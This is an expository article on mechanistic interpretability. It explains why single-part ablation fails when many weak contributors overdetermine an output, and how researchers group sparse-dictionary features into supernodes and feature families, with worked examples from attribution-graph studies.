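# Grouping many weak contributors into coarse causal variables: supernodes and feature families

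## Outputs produced by many small contributions

A language model is a neural network that reads text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Its internal workings emerge in training, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the trained parts compute. One common method is to switch off a single part and see whether the output changes. This works badly when many parts each push the output a little in the same direction, because the remaining parts are usually enough to produce much the same output. Some researchers therefore group such parts and treat the group as a single *coarse variable*, a variable whose value summarises the values of several finer ones.

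### A running sum

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel, move information from one token position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

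At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Multiplication distributes over addition, so the score of a token t splits into one term for each part that wrote to the stream:

logit(t) = uₜ·e + uₜ·c₁ + uₜ·c₂ + … + uₜ·cₙ

Here e is the embedding, cᵢ is the vector that part i added, and uₜ is the direction the matrix uses to score token t. The model also rescales the vector just before this step, so the split is exact only for a fixed scale factor. Terms can be negative. The top-ranked token has the largest total, but none of its terms has to be large.

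### Features and the Dallas prompt

It is not obvious what to count as a part, because the natural candidate, the individual MLP neuron, typically responds to many unrelated things. Researchers often train a second network, a sparse dictionary, to represent the model's activity with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active on any one input. These learned units are called *features*, and many of them match a concept a person would recognise, such as Texas. A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can write to several later layers.

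In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use cross-layer transcoders to build *attribution graphs*, each of which covers a single prompt. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input tokens, the most likely outputs, and error terms for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from one feature to another has a weight equal to the first feature's activity times the strength of the linear connection between them. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input. As a result, the graph doesn't show why attention moved the information it did. The graphs are also large, because about a hundred features are active at each token position. Even after pruning cuts the number of nodes tenfold, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

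The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote features for saying "Austin". There is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Each of these groups of features is a *supernode*, a set of nodes with related meanings that the researchers label and treat as one. (A *feature family*, by contrast, is a set of related features that researchers identify across many inputs.) As a check, the researchers suppressed the Texas supernode and activated a California supernode taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model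 answered "Sacramento".

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their Texas group has six features, in layers ranging from 4 to 20. They multiplied the activity of these features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. Sacramento became the top output with a probability of 0.303, while Austin fell from 0.441 to 0.087. This is good evidence that something in the Texas group matters, but because they changed all six features together, it doesn't show whether any single one does. The result also concerns only one prompt, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint write-up by researchers from five organisations, describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms.

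### Removing parts one at a time

*Ablation* means setting a part's activity to zero, or to some neutral value, to see what changes. *Steering* means multiplying the activity or adding to it, as with the factor of −4 above. Both are interventions on a *causal model*, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the others. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The question is often about an *actual cause*, which is what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion (this "Austin", on this prompt), as opposed to what tends to cause such outcomes. The simplest criterion is *but-for dependence*, which holds if the outcome would not have occurred had the candidate cause been different.

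A toy case makes the trouble with this criterion plain. Suppose that eleven features feed one token. Each is either active (1) or inactive (0), all count equally, and the token wins if at least six are active:

Y = 1 if F₁ + F₂ + … + F₁₁ ≥ 6, and Y = 0 otherwise

In this case, all eleven features are active. Ablating between one and five of them, which can be done in 1,023 ways, never changes the answer, but ablating all eleven does. A researcher who ablated the features one at a time and added up the results would conclude that they had no effect, although together they are the entire reason the model chose the token. This is *overdetermination*, in which more contributors are present than are needed to produce the outcome, so the outcome does not depend on any one of them.

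Measuring the score instead of the winner would help here, because removing one feature lowers the total from eleven to ten. But a feature's share of the score does not show whether it made the difference to the answer. In real networks the measured drop is also unreliable, because the other parts respond to the removal. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed top contributors from a twelve-layer model the size of GPT-2 small and found that the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of what the removed terms had added. The remaining parts compensated for the rest by changing their own outputs.

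The same work found something close to the toy case in a real model. Oskin divided the model into 46,080 parts, each an MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head, and studied predictions that the model made with a probability of at least 0.3. A median of 53 parts supplied 90 percent of the net push towards the predicted token. Removing the strongest contributors in order changed the answer only after thirteen were gone. Oskin also kept a chosen set of parts at the position where the model made the prediction and zeroed everything else there. A median of eight chosen parts was enough to produce the answer, while eight random parts failed on all 115 predictions. The sufficient set was not unique, since searches from two different starting points returned sets with no parts in common about a fifth of the time.

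The match with the toy case is imperfect. The parts are unequal, whereas the toy features are identical. Zeroing everything else also removes support for competing tokens, which makes it easier for a small set to determine the prediction. Some predictions also depend on a single part. In one of Oskin's worked examples, removing one attention channel in an early layer changes the answer. Overdetermination isn't universal, but it is common enough to undermine single-part tests as a general method.

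*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) shows a starker contrast between single and joint removal in a network that replaces ordinary MLP units with logical operations. One unit distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating it changed next-token predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a unit of log-probability), a negligible amount. Removing the direction that the unit shares with many others from the whole layer's output harmed predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. The paper calls this "redundancy, not irrelevance". The network's design is unusual, and removing a direction removes everything written along it, so the result is better evidence that the shared signal matters than that any particular list of units carries it.

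### Facts assembled from several sources

The many contributors to an output can also differ in kind. The best-known case in language models is from *Summing Up The Facts*, in which Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how models complete prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open research model. They split the logit as above, then divided each attention head's term by the tokens the head drew on, and found four mechanisms.

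When the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, subject heads draw on "Colosseum" and promote associated words such as "Italy" and "Rome". They do this regardless of what the prompt asks, so they still promote "basketball" when it asks for Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads draw on "country" and promote many countries, without particularly favoring the correct one. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the final position also promote a broad range of countries. Most of these mechanisms cannot produce the answer alone, but contributions from both the subject and the relation give "Italy" the highest total.

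Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, so the model outputs "true", while 8 scores −0.5, so it outputs "false". Neither circuit is sufficient alone, but both are necessary, so ablating either one changes the output for 12, and single-part tests work. In the eleven-feature case, no feature is sufficient or necessary. Chughtai and colleagues also reserve the word "additive" for contributions that differ in kind and exclude a model that adds two identical components, so the eleven equal features would not qualify.

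Factual recall plausibly combines different kinds of contribution that need one another, with several heads doing roughly the same job within each kind. If so, removing all the heads of one kind should have an effect even where removing a single head does not. Feature-level experiments offer some support for this. In an 18-layer model given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found one path from "sport" to sports in general and another from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. Ablating the supernode on either path had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a much smaller effect on the other supernode.

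The original evidence was modest, because the dataset was small and handwritten and a prompt counted as correctly answered if the right word was among the model's top ten. The general picture has held up so far, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites it as part of the current account of recall. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) test additivity more directly in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, though they divide the computation differently. They gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts about facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Information about the year can reach the answer through the tokens of the subject's name or directly at the final position. They measured how much each route raised the correct answer's score above a competitor's by blocking attention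 to the year everywhere except on that route.

The two separate gains summed to within 5 percent of the joint gain in three models and fell 7 percent short in the fourth. Both routes helped on 73 to 82 percent of the prompts where at least one did. These results show that separate lines of support for a fact can add up almost exactly, at least for this type of prompt. They do not replicate Chughtai and colleagues' findings, since the routes do not correspond to their four mechanisms, and the two routes together account for only 69 to 90 percent of the year's full effect.

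### One variable in place of many

A common proposal in this literature is to test the set of contributors instead of its individual members. In the toy case, let G be the number of active features. The model with eleven inputs then reduces to a model with one input, G, in which the token wins if G is at least 6. Setting G to zero changes the answer, so the but-for test, which failed for every individual feature, now succeeds. Ameisen and colleagues apply the same reasoning in practice. When their model completes an acronym, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the prompt, so the researchers treat the three features as a unit.

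Grouping the features is convenient, but it raises three questions. First, is the group really a cause of the answer when none of its members is? Theories of causation disagree. Second, what justifies this grouping over the alternatives? Passing the removal test cannot be the whole justification, because any six of the eleven features would also pass, and so would all eleven plus a hundred irrelevant ones. Third, what does the grouping conceal? A diagram that marks the group simply as "active" looks the same whether G is 11, when the answer survives the loss of any five features, or 6, when it survives the loss of none.

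## Why one concept is spread over many features

Dictionaries rarely have exactly one feature per concept, which is why features need to be grouped. The reasons for this duplication matter because different kinds call for different groups.

The simplest dictionary is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its own input through a layer of features. The input is a vector from inside the language model. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to the input, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. Training minimises

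loss = reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. (Some versions cap the number of active features instead.) Transcoders make a similar trade between accuracy and sparsity. Nothing in the loss asks for one feature per concept.

### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary tends to divide a concept more finely, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an early example from base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. A small dictionary had one feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. If only one of the three is active at a time, the split does not reduce sparsity.

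Ameisen and colleagues looked for splitting among features that make a model output a particular word. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and searched for a feature active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and features appeared to be less general in larger dictionaries. Each feature may correspond to a different kind of context in which "during" comes next. But a feature that missed a single prompt would fail this test, so the result doesn't distinguish a concept that has split completely from a general feature with a few gaps.

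Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting with simple classifiers that predicted a word's first letter from the activity of a few features. In one dictionary for Gemma-2 2B, one feature responded to tokens starting with a capital L and another to tokens starting with a lower-case l. A classifier using both features did clearly better than a classifier using only one, whereas for the letter N a second feature hardly helped. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Sparser dictionaries had more splits.

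The right group for a split concept is the union of its parts, which counts as active whenever any member is. How many parts to merge depends on the question. For example, the two L features belong together in a study of spelling but not in a study of capitalisation. Each supernode also belongs to a single prompt, so two "say 'during'" supernodes from different prompts may share few or no members, which makes it hard to tell whether the same mechanism is at work in both.

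Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. That is sparser, but "blue" and "square" now correspond to three features each, and the blue-square feature belongs to both sets. The groups of features that recover these two concepts therefore have to overlap.

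### Feature absorption

In *feature absorption*, a general feature remains but does not activate on certain cases, and more specific features activate instead. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2 2B that appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word. A feature for the word "short" activated instead.

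The decoder direction of the "short" feature was only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature and ablated what was left, the effect almost disappeared, so the "short" feature was supplying the first letter.

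Chanin and colleagues also prove that a sparsity penalty can reward this. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for whatever is specific to "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The model represents other S-words as p and "short" as p + c. Now take a dictionary with two features, whose weights depend on a number δ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

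- Feature 1 has encoder direction p − δc and decoder direction p.
- Feature 2 has encoder direction c and decoder direction c + δp.

| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Reconstruction | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (other S-words) | 1 | 0 | p | 1 |
| p + c ("short") | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c | 2 − δ |

The reconstruction is perfect for any value of δ. If other S-words occur with probability a and "short" with probability b, the average activity is a + b(2 − δ), which falls as δ rises. In a toy experiment by the same researchers, the general concept was present in 25 percent of inputs and the specific one in 5 percent, so a = 0.20 and b = 0.05. Full absorption (δ = 1) then lowers the average activity from 0.30 to 0.25 without reducing accuracy.

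The proof covers only dictionaries of this form, so it doesn't guarantee that training will produce absorption, but training did produce it in the toy experiment. A dictionary with four features recovered four concepts correctly when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside another, more general one, the general concept's feature stopped activating whenever the specific concept's feature was active. Absorption was partial when the specific concept occurred with the general one 95 percent of the time, with the general feature activating at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

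Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and they found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

Absorption makes simple membership lists inadequate. If a "starts with S" group leaves out the "short" feature, it will miss that word, and ablating the group will not stop the model from spelling it. If the group includes the feature, ablating it also removes everything else the feature contributes about "short". In the example, the weighted sum feature 1 + δ × feature 2 works, since it equals 1 for every S-word, including "short". The right variable here is this total amount that all features write along the general "starts with S" direction.

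### Features that tile a curve

Some families exist because the quantity they represent has many values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They found ten features that together cover the range of counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls.

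The researchers then averaged the model's internal vectors at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among the 150 averages, which lay along a twisting curve. The ten features alone reproduced this curve closely. Such a curve is called a *feature manifold*. A model might plausibly use one because a separate dimension for every count would be wasteful, while 150 points along a straight line would either be too close together to distinguish or require some very long vectors. The researchers could also change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average vector for the true count with the average for another count in only those six dimensions.

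This differs from splitting, because dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve in much the same way. Some splitting also occurred, with three features covering roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters. One responded at all line widths, another mainly on long lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line.

Leask and colleagues recount an earlier example, in which Engels and colleagues (2024) found a cluster of GPT-2 features whose combined output for the names of the weekdays forms a circle.

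For these families, the right group is the whole set, treated as one variable with many values, such as a character count or a day of the week. The number of active features was a good summary in the eleven-feature toy case, but it would be nearly useless here because about two features are active at most counts, and the information is in which ones are active. Setting all ten features to zero removes the count without substituting another. To make the model treat 42 characters as 20, a researcher has to move along the curve by lowering some features and raising others.

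### The same content in successive layers

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it completes with "Denmark". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the attribution graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next.

A likely reason is that the residual stream vector grows exponentially in length from layer to layer in many models, including the 18-layer model. The model rescales the vector before each layer reads it, so an early layer's output becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that this growth lets a model drown out old information instead of deleting it. If so, later layers have to keep amplifying anything that needs to last. The growth is well documented, but its purpose is still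 a conjecture.

In this case it makes sense to group the whole chain as one signal that persists through the layers. But the members are not independent, so suppressing the first may weaken all the others, and adding up their activity would count the same information several times. A cross-layer transcoder can merge the chain into one feature, though this hides how the signal builds up. The Texas features in Gemma-2 2B, which are spread across layers, may partly be such a chain.

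### Finding families across many inputs

One way to find related features is to compare their decoder directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Leask and colleagues used it to match features across eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each. They linked a feature in a larger dictionary to one in a smaller dictionary if their similarity exceeded 0.7, and treated each connected cluster as a family. For two Gemma dictionaries, they set the threshold at 0.4.

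They then checked the matches by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Features without a match tended to improve the reconstruction, which suggests that they carried new information. Closely matched features tended to make it worse, because the same content now appeared twice. So on average, similarity is a fair guide to shared content.

Similarity between features is less reliable in individual cases. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, matched each feature to its nearest neighbour in a smaller dictionary without requiring a minimum similarity. One resulting group contained luminous blue variables, Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models and Lyman break galaxies. These are a type of star, a family of cosmological models and a type of galaxy, and the most likely link is that their abbreviations (LBV, LTB and LBG) look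 alike. A minimum similarity would help with such cases but would also exclude features that are related. For example, the "short" feature had a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, and features for distant character counts can point in partly opposite directions.

O'Neill and colleagues also introduced a method that groups features by *co-activation*, meaning how often two features are active on the same input. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of more than 420,000 paper abstracts in astronomy and computer science, with one vector for each abstract. For each pair of features, they counted the abstracts on which both were active and divided by the number on which the first was active. They discarded values below 0.1 and kept the strongest links that joined the features without forming loops. Each remaining link pointed from the more common feature to the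 rarer one. A family consisted of a "parent" with no incoming links and all the "child" features reachable from it. The researchers then removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families.

The typical family had five to seven members. In astronomy, a parent and child were active together roughly 7 to 12 times as often as two children were, as one would expect of a general concept with several distinct special cases. In computer science the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so the hierarchy was much weaker. Between 23 and 41 percent of features belonged to a family that met the researchers' standard for interpretability. The researchers found that the families did not form curves like the weekday circle.

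In a search engine for papers, adjusting a whole feature family changed the results about as accurately as adjusting one feature, but it beat rewriting the query in words only when the aim was to reduce a concept's weight. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that removing a general concept requires suppressing all its special cases, whereas adding it does not require activating all of them. The same is probably true of supernodes. Suppressing an entire family is a natural intervention, but activating all its members at once may produce a combination that never normally occurs.

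An abstract covers several topics, so its vector activates general and specific features together. A language model's vector at a single token may behave differently. Co-activation also misses some related features because of how families arise. The features for capital and lower-case L never respond to the same token, so co-activation can link them only through a general "starts with L" feature, if one survives. When absorption is complete, the general feature is inactive whenever the specific one is active, so co-activation no longer links the two.

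Gurnee and colleagues took a third route and started from a known quantity, the character count. They computed each feature's average activity at every count and kept the ten whose activity varied strongly and smoothly. The method is precise, but the researcher has to know what to look for. Before the team tested features on artificial text with controlled line widths, they had dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, with no obvious differences between them.

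### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

Another approach changes the dictionary so that general concepts keep their own features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once. The first m₁ features have to reconstruct the input as well as they can alone, so do the first m₂, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors at every size. Early features therefore have to be broadly useful, while later ones can specialise.

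The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains feature 1 but not feature 2. On the input p + c, feature 1 alone produces (1 − δ)p, which leaves a squared error of 1 + δ². Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty by λδ, but it also adds δ² to the error. The loss is therefore lowest at δ = λ/2 instead of δ = 1, and λ/2 is close to zero when λ is small. This protection depends on the order of the features, because if the two always appear in the same nested dictionaries, the extra error vanishes and full absorption again gives the lowest loss.

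Tests broadly support this. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues found that the general features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder turned off when specific ones were active, while those of the Matryoshka version stayed on. On Gemma-2 2B, the Matryoshka version had less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites results from SAEBench, a set of standard tests, in which the design substantially reduced both splitting and absorption compared with other dictionaries. It also notes that the most useful features vary between training runs and sparsity levels. A family found in one dictionary may therefore have no exact counterpart in another.

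The order of the features also doesn't reveal which specific feature belongs to which general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier hierarchical designs in general, and adds that pairs matched by similarity are not necessarily parent and child. One of those designs, from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), uses matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. According to *Tree SAE*, this design recovered the structure of an artificial dataset with correlations within and between levels, while the Matryoshka version could not fully reconstruct it. But the design still learns its features independently, so someone has to work out the families afterwards.

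Leask and colleagues developed *meta-SAEs*, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the decoder directions of an existing dictionary. A meta-SAE breaks the dictionary's features into parts without changing the dictionary itself. A feature for Einstein, for example, splits into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts tend to resemble features from smaller dictionaries. All the features that share the "Germany" part form a natural family, and the Einstein feature can belong to several families at once, as the blue square example requires.

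Meta-SAEs may help reveal splitting and absorption, though they do not prevent either. Chanin and colleagues mention an earlier decomposition of an Einstein feature in which one part was "starts with E", the kind of content that a specific feature can absorb from a general one. They hope that extensions of meta-SAEs will reduce absorption, but they did not test this.

All these designs are meant for general concepts with special cases. None of the ten character-count features is a general concept that covers the others, and the Copenhagen features repeat one concept at the same level of generality. A better hierarchy would probably leave both families unchanged, so researchers would still have to group them.

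## Building supernodes by hand

Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand, one prompt at a time. They prune the attribution graph for a single output, label the nodes that remain, merge the ones that play the same role on that prompt, and draw a diagram with one box per group.

Researchers sorted model components by role before attribution graphs existed. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They sorted 26 attention heads into seven classes. Name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, negative name movers make it less likely, and backup name movers do little until researchers ablate the ordinary name movers. These classes apply across sentences built on the same template, whereas a supernode applies to one prompt and its membership can depend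 on that prompt's details.

### What pruning keeps

The main worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the researchers' 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so they first rank the nodes by influence on the output.

To compute influence, they replace every edge weight with its absolute value and rescale the edges so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. Suppose the output gets 0.6 of its input from feature X and 0.4 from feature Y, and Y gets half of its own input from X. The influence of Y is 0.4, while that of X is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. For a whole graph, if A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the matrix of influences is

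B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A covers paths of one length. If the graph includes several possible outputs, the researchers weight them by their probabilities.

They then keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the total influence, and the edges that account for about 98 percent of what is left. This typically cuts the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary, and the choice makes a large difference. For a similar prompt about an "International Advanced Security Group", they report the following:

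| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from error or pruned nodes.

The ranking uses absolute values, so it keeps features that strongly suppress the output as well as those that strongly promote it. A researcher who merges features on the same topic may therefore combine features with opposite effects.

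Pruning is also more likely to remove a concept that is spread across many weak features. Suppose one feature with an influence of 0.10 represents one concept, and twenty features with an influence of 0.005 each represent another. The two concepts have the same total influence, but the twenty weak features will rank near the bottom, and a strict threshold could remove all of them. Grouping comes after pruning, so it cannot bring them back. This is awkward for a method meant partly to handle many weak contributors, though a looser threshold reduces the problem.

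Some influences are missing from the graph. "National" has almost no effect on "DAG" in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which attribution graphs do not explain.

### Labelling the nodes

A node stands for one feature at one token position, so a feature active on two words appears as two nodes. To label a node, a researcher looks at passages that activate the feature, the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the other nodes it connects to.

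The easiest features to label are near the two ends of the model. Input features, common in early layers, respond to a particular token or a few closely related ones. Output features, common in late layers, promote particular tokens and get labels such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the researcher often has to use all three kinds of evidence to label them. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but found human ones more reliable. Even so, in their work on addition they initially mislabeled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5.

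Two features can also look alike but do different things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a pair that are both active when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to text about the colour green, mostly in computer code, and both promote green-related tokens. Inhibiting one of them changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other leaves it unchanged.

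Redundancy could explain the lack of effect, but the two features also feed into different parts of the model. The one that changes the answer promotes features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other promotes features for writing colours as hex codes, the six-character codes used on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

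The same team then assembled ten sets of three to five look-alike features. In each set, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited, and the team asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activates each feature, and 0.446 when it also saw the tokens that the feature promotes. It scored 0.381 with the activating text and a list of downstream features, and 0.355 with all three.

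The team chose sets whose members looked alike, which partly explains the poor result for activating text, and ten sets is a small sample. Still, the experiment suggests that connections carry information missing from the usual descriptions, and that a group based only on similar contexts may include features that contribute nothing to the answer.

### Deciding what belongs together

In Ameisen and colleagues' approach, researchers can group nodes into a supernode because they are active in similar contexts, have similar links to particular input or output tokens, or have similar edges to and from the rest of the graph. Which similarity matters depends on the claim the researcher wants to make about the mechanism.

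In the acronym example, the researchers claim that the model takes one letter from each of three words. Features at "Digital" promote features at the end of the prompt for saying D, which the researchers label "say D_", with the underscore standing for any letter. Features at "Analytics" do the same for A. Both sets lead to "say DA_", and features at "Group" supply the final letter for "say DAG".

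The three features that respond to "Digital" can go in one supernode because this claim depends only on the word's first letter. They also have positive edges to the same downstream nodes. On a prompt where capitalisation mattered, their edges might differ, and a single supernode could hide the distinction that explained the answer.

The researchers also generally prefer that the members of a supernode promote one another and that the members' effects on any given downstream node have the same sign.

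The preference about signs matters because a box in a diagram represents the total effect of its features. Suppose two features both respond to a player's name, and one adds 3 to the score for "basketball" while the other subtracts 2. Merged, they look like one weak supporter with an effect of 1, although each has a larger effect on its own. Features with similar inputs often affect the output in opposite directions, according to *ADAG* (2026), which proposes an algorithm for forming supernodes. Wang and colleagues had a similar reason to give negative name movers their own class.

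The preference for mutual promotion is harder to apply. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so earlier members of a group can promote later ones but not the reverse, and members in the same layer cannot promote each other. The chain of Copenhagen features fits the preference well because each feature activates the next. The eleven features in the toy case do not fit it, since none of them affects another, yet they are the clearest case for grouping. It makes most sense to treat mutual promotion as evidence that features carry the same signal, not as a requirement for grouping them.

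The graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" contains a much looser group, the "Michael Jordan" supernode. It includes features that respond to "Michael", a layer 1 feature that already responds to the full name, and features for other celebrities. It also includes polysemantic features, which respond to several unrelated things. One responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues include such features if they share something relevant to the prompt.

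The three "Digital" features are variants of one another, and a reader could guess the group's members from its label. That isn't true of the "Michael Jordan" group, whose members are grouped because they all help supply information about Jordan at that point in the prompt, through what the researchers call a complex set of mechanisms. This grouping is probably good enough to support the claim that one path leads from the name to basketball, but it doesn't show that the model has a dedicated Michael Jordan unit, or how the model recognises him. The grouping also depends on the prompt. The "synergy" feature, for example, would belong in a different group on a prompt about corporate mergers.

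Some claims require researchers to keep similar features apart. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the second line begins, the graph contains features for the rhyming sound, which promote features for possible final words such as "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features at the line break promote "say 'rabbit'" features at the end of the second line.

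These "rabbit" nodes all concern the same word, but the planned word and the later instruction to say it need separate supernodes. The claim in this case is that the model chooses a rhyme in advance and then writes towards it, and that claim depends on when the features are active. A researcher who grouped purely by topic might put all the nodes in one box, and the diagram would then no longer show the evidence for planning.

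### Edges between supernodes

Once the groups are in place, the diagram needs arrows between them. It would be possible to average the edges from the source group to each member of the target group, but some members may get much of their input from other members. Ameisen and colleagues give those members less weight:

edge from S to T = (f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₙaₙ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here the target group T has n members. For member i, aᵢ is the fraction of its input that comes from the source group S, and fᵢ is the fraction that comes from outside T.

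Take a target group with two members. The first gets all its input from outside the group (f₁ = 1.0), including 0.4 from the source. The second gets half its input from the first member (f₂ = 0.5) and 0.2 from the source. The edge is

(1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33

A simple average would be 0.30. The weighted figure is closer to the first member's 0.4 because the second member partly repeats what the first has received. A member with no outside input would rightly have a weight of zero, since we learn nothing from it about what drives the group.

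These numbers depend on how the researcher draws the groups. If the researcher left the second member as a separate node, the edge from the source to the first member would be 0.40 and the edge to the second would be 0.20, even though the model would be the same. An arrow in a supernode diagram therefore summarizes the model's connections under one grouping.

The edges also show proportions, not absolute amounts. In the acronym graph, "say D_" has six features while "say _A" has one. Two such groups could receive the same share of their input from a source and still differ greatly in their effect on the output. This is one reason the researchers needed different steering strengths for different supernodes.

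### Time and judgement

In the open-source interface from Hanna and colleagues, a user clicks through the pruned graph, pins the important nodes to a separate panel, and groups and labels them there. The page's URL stores the result, so a program can later retrieve the supernodes and intervene on them.

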